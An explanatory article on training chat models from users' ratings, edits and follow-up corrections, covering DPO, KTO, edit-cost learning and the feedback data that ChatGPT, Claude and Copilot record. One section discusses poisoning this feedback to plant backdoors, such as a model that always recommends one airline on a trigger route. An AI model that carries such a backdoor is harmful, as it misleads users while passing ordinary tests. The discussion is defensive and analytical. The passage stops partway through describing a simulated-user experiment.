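# Training chatbots on their users' corrections, and the risk of poisoned data

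## What does it mean to train a chatbot on its users' corrections?

A chatbot is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a small piece of text) after another. The model learns its behaviour from examples, and users produce new ones when they correct the chatbot's answers or complain about them. Training on users' corrections means collecting these reactions and using them to adjust the model. The company gets evidence about real tasks that it would otherwise have to pay for, but every user, including dishonest ones, also gets some influence over what the model later writes for everyone else.

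Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email to a supplier about a late delivery. The draft opens with "Dear Sir or Madam". The user changes that to "Hi Marta", leaves the rest alone and sends it. This is a user edit, a change that a user makes directly to the text or code a model produced, and it creates a before-and-after pair. The user could have responded in other ways. Clicking the thumbs-down button would have rated that single answer. Asking for a second draft and picking the better of the two would have ranked one answer above another. Typing "too formal, I know her" would have been a follow-up correction, a later message in which the user says or implies that the previous answer was wrong or unsuitable. Closing the window would have given no explicit feedback, so the user's opinion would have to be inferred. Products differ in how much of this they keep in the deployment log, the stored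 record of prompts, answers and user actions.

### Where the data normally comes from

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a person asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers, making it more likely to produce them. In preference training, the last stage, people judge answers the model has produced, and training shifts it towards the ones they liked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

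Paid annotators normally supply the human part. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made from its earlier GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For the preference stage, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The final round of training used a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

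This is little data next to a pretraining corpus, but it changed the model a great deal. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The judges came from the same pool as the trainers, which might have biased the result in InstructGPT's favour, but a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. It matters who makes these judgements, because a few tens of thousands of them can outweigh a hundredfold difference in model size.

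Users already supplied most of the prompts by typing them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on their data. But contractors decided which answers were good, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer intended. No contractor could have known about Marta, for example. Two contractors gave the same verdict about 73% of the time, a rate that Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high for the task.

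### From a judgement to a changed model

The basic unit of preference training is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. To train on such pairs, developers need something that connects a person's choice with a number they can raise or lower. A popular option is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score and sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

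$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to that prompt, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the gap is 1 and about 95% when the gap is 3. The formula allows for slips and differences of taste, because it makes an odd choice unlikely but not impossible, but it has no term for a person who picks the worse answer on purpose.

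Nobody can observe the scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score answers. Developers train it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. This raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those that people judged. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

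Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. For any scoring rule $r$, the best model under that penalty is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

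where $\pi_r$ is the best model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is the awkward part, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so both answers in a pair share it, and it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} \right) \right].$$

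Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

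At the start the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the "Hi Marta" draft and halves that of "Dear Sir or Madam", with $\beta$ at 0.1. The number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. Every step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, and the push is stronger for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate. But the weighting can also amplify false labels. If the model has otherwise learned to rank the answers correctly, a pair with a false label counts as ranked the wrong way round. Its weight can grow to as much as twice its starting value, while the weight of correctly labelled pairs that the model has already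 learned falls towards zero.

DPO became popular because it is simple. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as easier to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. But DPO needs pairs of answers to compare, and a thumbs-down rates only one answer.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, takes the same log-ratio as DPO, $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. A good answer contributes the value $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$, a bad one contributes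 $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))$, and training maximises the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count, respectively.

Those weights matter because good and bad labels rarely arrive in equal numbers. With ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each good one ten to fifteen times, which would also multiply the effect of a false thumbs-up. When they discarded 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, KTO still outperformed DPO on the full set. In another test, on conversations that volunteers had written and rated, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, and KTO again outperformed DPO. These labels came from research datasets, where the winner of a pair became "good" and the loser "bad" (an assumption they admit is naive), so the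 tests are weak evidence of how well KTO would work with feedback buttons in a live product.

Unlike DPO, KTO reduces a label's influence on training towards zero when the label is very far from what the model currently favours. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this may protect against mislabelled data, but it also risks ignoring hard examples that the model needs. A user who correctly points out a serious error can look just like one who clicked the wrong button. The researchers recommend KTO for good-or-bad labels and for noisy pairs, and DPO for pairs with little noise or contradiction. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to a different kind of text generator, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to code.

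### What users offer, and what the provider cannot know

All of these methods can use judgements from users instead of contractors. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) argue for learning from users' edits. People edit drafts because they need the result, so the data costs nothing extra and grows with use. They also want to get the task right, so Misra and colleagues expect the edits to be of reasonable quality. And users often cannot write their preferences into a prompt, or do not know they have them until they see a draft they dislike. Ethayarajh and colleagues make a similar point about good-or-bad labels, which are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preference pairs.

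A user's stake in an email is a good reason to trust their edit to it, but it doesn't show that the model should write other people's emails the same way. Changing a greeting to "Hi Marta" might mean that the model is too stiff in general, that this supplier is a friend, or that the user's employer has a house style, and the log looks the same in each case. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may improve an answer only partly, and that the people who use the model later may differ from the people in the logs. When OpenAI used contractors, it at least knew whom it had screened and what it had asked them to do.

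Pooling feedback from many users does not make it fully reliable either. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO, under its default settings, favours the majority when feedback conflicts, and that people who give feedback may not represent the population. A provider that counts accounts also has to consider whether each one belongs to a different person.

### When the corrections are false on purpose

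Data poisoning means placing false or malicious examples in training data to change the trained model. The aim may be general damage or something narrower, such as a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. A model with a backdoor might give sound travel advice on every route except one, where it always recommends the same airline. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning of generative models as a threat to both availability (the system stops being usable) and integrity (its output stops being trustworthy), and lists backdoors under integrity.

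The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied, and it means little without the size of the dataset. According to slides by Vassilev, poisoning about 0.001% of the examples, or one in 100,000, can induce failures. At that rate, InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would contain a third of one poisoned example, so the figure can only apply to much larger datasets. For pretraining data, the percentage may be the wrong measure, since Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) reported an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model, whatever its size.

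OpenAI's early practice limited how much one person could influence the model. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID, about 0.6% of the 31,000 in the final round, and contractors rather than customers judged the answers. Training directly on corrections removes the contractor, so the same stranger writes the prompt and decides what counts as a good reply.

Critics were worried about this by the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The writer Baldur Bjarnason argued in his newsletter that people had underestimated the product's security flaws. In *Poisonings, Corporations, and other links*, a post from early May, he stressed that attackers could also poison a model during fine-tuning. On 25 May the security specialist Bruce Schneier relayed the essay on his blog as *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (2023), calling it "interesting". In the passage Schneier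 quoted, Bjarnason argued that people who manipulate search rankings for money had every reason to try the same on ChatGPT, and that they might have been doing so for months. Outsiders could not tell, he wrote, because OpenAI did not disclose how it checked the prompts it trained on. His argument rested on this secrecy rather than on any known attack, but his point about the secrecy was fair. The InstructGPT paper had described removing duplicates and personal information and capping each user's share, but those steps do not test for bad faith.

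Some of Schneier's readers doubted that poisoning was the main problem, and one of them, Clive Robinson, doubted that filtering could work at all. He argued that anyone who knew enough to separate false data from true would not need data from untrusted sources. This seems too strong for corrections, because a provider can recognise that an edit is absurd even if it could not have guessed the correction "Hi Marta". But the provider would have to check, and outsiders could not see whether it did. In June the software developer Simon Willison tried to write something reassuring about a related fear, that ChatGPT might memorise what people typed and repeat it to others. He gave up for lack of information and titled his post *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input* (2023).

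## What can a chat product record when a user corrects it?

Willison wanted to know what OpenAI did with the data it collected. It is easier to find out what a provider can collect, because anyone can look at a chatbot's controls and read its terms of use. A chat product already stores the prompt and the answer because it needs them to continue the conversation. To learn from a correction, the provider also needs a record of the user's reaction, and that record often contains little information.

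| What the user does | What the product can store | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rates an answer | The answer, the thumb, sometimes a reason or comment | Which part was wrong, and what would have been better |
| Chooses between two answers | The prompt, both answers and the choice | Whether the user read both, and whether either was good |
| Regenerates an answer | Both answers, and a verdict if the product asks for one | Why the user wanted another |
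| Edits the answer in the product | The draft and the revised text, if the product keeps both | The reason for the edit, and whether the untouched text is right |
| Accepts or rejects suggested code | The suggestion, the decision and the surrounding code | Whether the code worked |
| Sends a follow-up correction | The user's words and the conversation before them | Which part of the answer the user means |
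| Copies the answer into another program | At most, a click on the copy button | Everything that happens next |

### Ratings, comments and choices

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing ChatGPT as a free research preview partly to get users' feedback. *Appendix 2*, a supplementary file hosted by Springer Nature, reproduces the notices that came with the preview, including a warning that OpenAI's "AI trainers" might review conversations to improve its systems. A trainer could therefore read a user's complaint even if no button recorded it.

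*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) traces how ChatGPT's feedback controls changed. In December 2022, users could send OpenAI free-form comments through a Google form, as part of a competition to find risks and harms, with prizes of $500 in credits for its developer service. The chat window had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In May 2023, clicking one opened a comment box with checkboxes based on a common formula in AI research, "helpful, honest, and harmless". By May 2024, a list of reasons had replaced the comment box. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe these changes as a narrowing from open forms to single buttons.

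A rating alone gives very little information. Someone who gives the email to Marta a thumbs-down may dislike the greeting, the length or a wrong delivery date. Offering a list of reasons helps a bit, but no short list will include "I know her". A comment could explain that and might even contain the right greeting, but people write comments much less often than they click. Of the 526 ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in May 2023, 76% had used the thumbs and 29% had written a comment. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53% did so in at least about half of their sessions, while 26% of those who had written comments did so that often. Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who gave feedback, and they warn that their sample doesn't represent any wider group. Their figures are therefore better evidence that rating is more common than commenting than of how many ordinary users do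 either.

Users could not change their feedback after submitting it, even if they later discovered that an answer they had liked was false. Ratings of factual answers may therefore reflect how convincing an answer looked when the user first read it.

When a user regenerates an answer, the provider gets a second answer to the same prompt. In May 2023, ChatGPT then displayed a question about whether the new answer was better, worse or the same, and 63% of the people in the survey had replied to it at some point. A reply of "better" or "worse" turns the two answers into a preference pair. "The same" is harder to use because the basic Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. If the user ignores the question, the provider knows only that the user wanted another answer, perhaps because the first was bad or because they were collecting ideas.

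By May 2024 ChatGPT also sometimes asked users to choose between two answers shown side by side. Each choice produces a preference pair, but it doesn't show whether the user read both answers. In a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, an iPad user reported that the layout cut off a few characters at the edge of each answer, and that when short of time they skipped the comparison or picked an answer at random. One complaint can't show how common this is, but a random choice is recorded in the same way as a considered one. The preference pair also doesn't show whether the user thought both answers were poor.

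### Edits inside the product

An edit can show what the user wanted, unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 3 October 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) announced a separate window in ChatGPT for writing and coding projects. VentureBeat reported at the launch that users could edit the chatbot's output directly in this window or ask the chatbot to change only a selected part.

Canvas kept earlier versions of a document. According to OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, a "Show changes" button marked the additions and deletions between versions, for both text and code. The product could therefore make a before-and-after pair. Users could also highlight a passage and type a request about it, which links a complaint to particular words. When ChatGPT suggested a change, the user could apply it, edit the passage by hand or close the comment, so users could judge suggestions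 about prose much as they judge suggested code.

OpenAI later moved editing back into the conversation. *ChatGPT evolves into an office suite with new formatting blocks* (Gülen, 2025) reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT had begun to adapt its layout to tasks such as writing an email, with a small toolbar for highlighted text. OpenAI withdrew Canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking on 28 May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Paying users could keep it for a limited time by choosing older models. Its replacements are writing blocks and code blocks, which are editable areas within a chat response.

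The user who writes to Marta can now click into such a block and change the greeting. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* explains that edits save with the conversation after a short delay, and that ChatGPT can use the latest version when the user asks a follow-up question. It is less clear whether the model's original draft is saved too. The page describes undo and redo for recent AI-assisted edits, but no version history like the one in Canvas. If OpenAI kept only the final text, it would have a good email but couldn't tell what the user had corrected.

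*Canvas again*, a forum request to restore Canvas, argued that writing blocks preserve pieces of text, whereas Canvas had preserved the structure of a whole project. That structure might also matter for training, because the reason for an edit in one chapter can lie in another.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI added two more places to edit, Pages for shared documents and Slides for presentations, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. People can write in either one themselves or ask ChatGPT to revise it. Several people can work on the same file, so the provider would have to track who wrote which words to distinguish corrections to the model's text from edits to a colleague's.

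Even a complete before-and-after pair doesn't record why the user made the change, as with the edit to "Hi Marta". It also doesn't show whether the user thought the unchanged sentences were good, thought they were good enough, or didn't read them. Turning such a pair into a training example requires assumptions about both the user's reason and the unchanged sentences.

### Code suggestions and the next message

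Programmers often correct a model in the same program where it makes its suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, proposes code while the user works, and the user can accept the proposal, change it or carry on without it. The product can therefore record a decision about a specific piece of code without a feedback button. But accepting code does not mean that it works. A programmer may accept ten lines because they are quicker to fix than to write, or delete them five minutes later. Rejection is just as ambiguous, since the suggestion may have been wrong or merely unnecessary.

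Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers a similar opportunity. Since July 2026, according to the release notes, programmers have been able to edit its proposed changes directly in the diff, the view that shows which lines a change adds or removes.

The user's next message is the only one of these signals that needs no special interface control, because every chat product has to store it. "Too formal, I know her" contains a complaint, a reason and a strong hint about the remedy. But the provider has to recognise the message as feedback and work out what it refers to. A user who changes the subject may be satisfied or may have given up. A later section covers how often follow-up messages contain usable feedback.

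A follow-up correction can also be written by a model. In a beta feature from October 2026, on by default for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan, Codex predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box, where the user can accept it with the Tab key and edit it before sending. If someone accepts a predicted complaint, the log will contain a correction that a model wrote and a person only approved. Unless OpenAI marks such messages, it could mistake its model's guesses for independent human judgement.

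### Corrections made in another program

Suppose the user copies the email into a mail program, changes the greeting and sends it. ChatGPT's log ends with "Dear Sir or Madam" and no complaint. It would look the same if the user had sent the draft unchanged, or had thrown it away and phoned Marta instead. This is the largest gap in the record, so a provider cannot safely treat silence as approval. The edits that the product does record come from people who finish their work inside it, and they may do different work from everyone else.

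Chat products make it easy to take a draft elsewhere to edit. Canvas could export a document to Word or PDF, and OpenAI recommended this for continuing to edit in other tools, among other uses. A writing block lets users copy the text or open an email draft in a mail program. ChatGPT can also send some email drafts itself, and the final wording then passes through OpenAI's product. If a user pastes the corrected version back into the chat to ask for something else, the provider could match it with the earlier answer. In most other cases, the provider has no record of the edit.

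Two features from 2026 could narrow the gap by bringing ChatGPT closer to where people make corrections. ChatGPT for Word, released in September, puts the chatbot in a sidebar next to the document, where it can revise selected text. Computer History, available in the Mac app since August, records what the user does in chosen programs and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. It records "interaction events" rather than screenshots, and it is off by default. In the release notes, OpenAI presents Computer History as a way to continue work without explaining everything again. It doesn't mention training on this activity or collecting the changes that people type by hand in Word, so the notes don't show that OpenAI collects those corrections.

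### What the terms allow

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on content from its services for individuals, including ChatGPT and Codex, unless the user opts out. The setting that controls this, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Opting out keeps new conversations out of training. Temporary chats are excluded regardless of the setting, unless the user saves one as a regular chat.

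If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Someone who objects to one greeting at the end of a long discussion of a supplier's contract may therefore make the whole discussion available for training. A reader could easily miss this exception, because the version of the policy on OpenAI's main website dated 13 March 2026 had no paragraph about feedback after an opt-out. The exception makes some practical sense, since a rating is hard to interpret without the messages that led to it, but a user who rates one answer may not expect to share everything above it.

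The opt-out has other limits. Changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect Codex's separate setting for additional material from the user's coding environment. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if a user with a personal account has turned sharing off. OpenAI says the purpose is to improve safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains on ordinary consumer chats and coding sessions only with the user's permission, except for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* treats feedback separately. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The passage on feedback does not mention the user's training choice. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using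 the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but could make it harder to notice that one person supplied many of the ratings, unless Anthropic checks before removing the link.

GitHub changed its terms in 2026, and its announcement is the most explicit about corrections. GitHub said that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from users of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless they opted out. The data it may collect includes "Outputs accepted or modified by you", thumbs ratings, the code around the user's cursor, file names and how the user moves through a project. GitHub excludes interaction data from people who opt out, and its announcement describes no exception for ratings like the one OpenAI makes.

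Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users who don't opt out give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on what they type and what Copilot produces. GitHub does not train on private code merely because the code is stored there, but it may train on a private snippet that Copilot processes while the user is working. When a user opts out, GitHub promises to stop collecting this data from then on, but does not promise to delete what it has already collected.

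OpenAI does not train by default on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or on data that developers send through its API, which connects other software to its models. API customers can choose to share data, including feedback and evaluation data. GitHub likewise does not train on data from Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise. As a result, many corrections people make at work are unavailable for training by default, while a stranger with a free personal account can contribute some.

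### What companies are known to do

A company that has permission to train on something may not do so. OpenAI is more definite about conversations, stating that ChatGPT improves by further training on them unless people opt out. OpenAI does not explain which conversations it selects, or whether it treats a user's complaint differently from any other message.

There is firmer evidence for the feedback buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu, citing OpenAI's account of GPT-4, report that the company took answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. OpenAI was therefore using feedback from the interface in preference training by the time of GPT-4. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on matters such as tone and relevance, which could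 mean that the company trained on ratings or that employees read complaints and decided what to change.

GitHub announced in 2026 that over the previous year it had begun training on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. It gave no figures and did not separate the effect of edits from that of prompts, ratings or surrounding code. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't show that the code was better.

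When a user edits a writing block, ChatGPT saves the edited version with the conversation. OpenAI's terms allow the company to train on consumer conversations, so they probably cover the change to "Hi Marta". No public source shows that OpenAI trains on such edits by comparing the user's version with the model's.

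## How does an edited answer become a training example?

Suppose a provider saves both versions of the email to Marta. The record has three parts: the context $x$, which is the user's request and anything else the model could see, the model's answer $y$, and the edited answer $y'$. Misra and colleagues observe that such a record supports three kinds of training that researchers usually study separately. A developer can train the model to write $y'$, train it to prefer $y'$ to $y$, or measure how much the user changed $y$ and train the model to write answers that need less editing.

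### One email, three training examples

Suppose a chatbot drafts "Dear Sir or Madam, our order is late. When will it arrive?" and the user changes "Dear Sir or Madam" to "Hi Marta". If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the draft has 15 tokens and the edited version has 13.

In supervised fine-tuning, the edited email becomes the target. Training maximises the average of $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, where $\pi(y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the edited answer. This makes the model more likely to begin with "Hi Marta" after a similar request, and also reinforces the eleven tokens that the user left unchanged. The example doesn't include the draft, so it doesn't mark "Dear Sir or Madam" as a mistake.

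In preference training, such as DPO, the edited email is the chosen answer and the draft is the rejected one. Normally a model writes both answers and a person only picks the better one, but here the person wrote part of the chosen answer.

The third use needs a number. Edit cost measures how much of an answer the user changed, and Misra and colleagues base it on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In the email, the user replaces "Dear" with "Hi" and "Sir" with "Marta", then deletes "or" and "Madam". Dividing these four operations by the length of the draft gives

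$$c = \frac{\Delta(y, y')}{|y|} = \frac{4}{15} \approx 0.27.$$

A cost of 0 means the user changed nothing. The cost can exceed 1 only if the user's version is longer than the draft. To train on these costs, a developer first fits a model that predicts the edit cost of any answer to a given request. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to move the chat model towards answers with a low predicted cost, as in RLHF but with a penalty in place of a reward.

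Edit cost counts changed words regardless of how much they matter. If the order had arrived with parts missing, the user would have to replace "late" with "incomplete". That edit has a cost of 1/15, about 0.07, which is a quarter of the edit cost of the new greeting, even though it changes what the supplier has to do. Edit cost also doesn't record the content of the correction, so no one could recover "Hi Marta" from 0.27.

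When the log contains no edit, Misra and colleagues set $y' = y$, so the draft becomes its own SFT target and gets a cost of zero. If the user corrected the draft in a mail program, SFT will reinforce "Dear Sir or Madam" and the cost model will learn that the draft was perfect. DPO avoids this mistake because the two texts would be identical, so their terms in the loss would cancel and the model would learn nothing from them.

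### How each use can fail

People often stop editing when the text is good enough. If a user fixes the greeting but leaves a clumsy closing sentence, SFT trains the model to write the clumsy sentence too.

Misra and colleagues work out how much this matters. They compare everything with an ideal model $\pi_\star$, the one that would cause the least editing without straying too far from the starting model. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability, over all possible drafts, that a user turns the draft into the best answer. Under their assumptions about users, editing shrinks the distance to the ideal like this:

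$$\text{distance of edited answers from } \pi_\star \;\le\; (1-\gamma) \times \text{distance of drafts from } \pi_\star.$$

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. Editing leaves at most 20% of the distance if $\gamma$ is 0.8, and at most 90% if $\gamma$ is 0.1. More records help the model imitate the edited answers more exactly, but they cannot make it better than those answers.

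A provider could get further by releasing the retrained model, collecting edits to its better drafts, and training again. Ignoring sampling error, ten rounds with $\gamma$ at 0.1 would bring the bound down to about 35% of the original distance, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Misra and colleagues prove that such a procedure works under their assumptions if each round collects enough records, but they did not test it in their experiments.

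Preference training works better with half-finished edits because it only requires $y'$ to be better than $y$. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) applies the same idea to systems such as search engines, where a user responds to a result with a slightly improved one that need not be the best possible. It gives learning algorithms whose average regret, meaning the average shortfall in usefulness to the user, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the guaranteed limit on the shortfall. The algorithms need no measure of how useful any result was, only the information that the user's version was an improvement. The paper tests them on film recommendations and web search, where clicks can stand in for corrections.

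Training on comparisons requires good coverage of possible answers. Under the DPO guarantee that Misra and colleagues derive, more records are needed when the models under consideration differ mainly on answers that rarely appear in the log. For example, if the two emails in every logged pair differ only in their greeting, training doesn't favor short emails over rambling ones, and the trained model could begin to ramble without increasing its loss.

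The two versions in an edited pair are also unusually alike. Eleven of the thirteen tokens in the email to Marta appear in the draft as well. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), which uses synthetic edits to train models that summarise clinical text, warns that DPO may work poorly on such pairs because it rewards many tokens in one version while penalising the same tokens in the other.

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, had already proposed a way round this. Their method, SALT (Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training), lines up the two versions to find which tokens the user kept, added or removed. For kept or added tokens, training minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the token, so $p$ rises. For removed tokens, it minimises $-\log(1-p)$, so $p$ falls. In the email, SALT would make "Dear Sir or Madam" less likely, and "Hi Marta"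 and the unchanged text more likely.

A learned cost fails in a different way because the cost model, like a reward model, is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. Reinforcement learning favours any answer with a low predicted cost, even when the prediction is wrong. If users rarely edited short drafts, for instance, the cost model might predict almost no editing for the one-word email "Late?".

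For their proofs, Misra and colleagues guard against this with a pessimistic rule that assigns each answer the highest cost given by any cost function that fits the log reasonably well. The rule is generally impractical to compute, and they did not run reinforcement learning on edit costs. Their analysis suggests that the approach needs the fewest records when edits leave many of an answer's problems unfixed, preference pairs cover the answers poorly and the true cost is simple to predict. The approach also requires the old model to have written good answers reasonably often.

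### What the theory assumes about users

These guarantees for SFT and DPO depend on what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user who receives answer $y$ turns it into $y'$. Suppose the ideal model would write the "Hi Marta" email four times as often as the formal one. The equation then requires users to be four times as likely to change the formal email into the friendly one as to do the reverse, for example 40% against 10%. Users may make some odd edits, but the ratio between these two probabilities must exactly match the ideal model's four to one.

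This plays the same role as the Bradley–Terry model does for ordinary preference pairs. It implies a Bradley–Terry formula in which expected edit cost replaces the hidden score. That formula justifies using DPO when a person wrote one of the two answers. The researchers also require that users have some chance of producing the best answer, whatever the draft.

Misra and colleagues show that the equation can hold in a toy setting with one best answer and any number of equally poor ones. They offer no evidence that real users behave this way, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

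Deleting text is easier than writing it. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) paid annotators to edit models' answers according to written feedback. Edits that ignored the feedback shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits left the length almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that annotators cut text because cutting takes less effort. If users often delete a useful paragraph but almost never add a missing one, the shorter answer counts as much better under the balance equation, though it may only be easier to produce by editing.

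People also abandon drafts. Wang and colleagues excluded answers from editing if most annotators rated them unhelpful, because those answers would have needed complete rewriting. A chatbot user who gets such an answer may leave without correcting it, and then the log contains no correction. Pooling many users adds another problem, because the equation describes a single editing habit and a single ideal. A customer who writes to Marta as a friend and a lawyer who writes to her about a breach of contract would edit the same draft in opposite directions. Someone who makes answers worse on purpose violates the assumption entirely.

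DPO might still work if users satisfy the equation only roughly, since it is useful for learning human preferences even though no formula fits them exactly. But the proofs don't guarantee this.

### A test with simulated users

Misra and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and a second model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. For each type of source article, the simulated user had a hidden list of preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing", and edited the answer to fit them. Llama wasn't given the list or the type of article, so it had to infer both from the edits.

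The researchers simulated two kinds of user. "Strong" users applied every preference on the list, while "weak" users applied a random selection each time. Each kind edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. The trained models then answered 200 new requests per task, and a strong user edited those answers, regardless of which kind had edited the training data.

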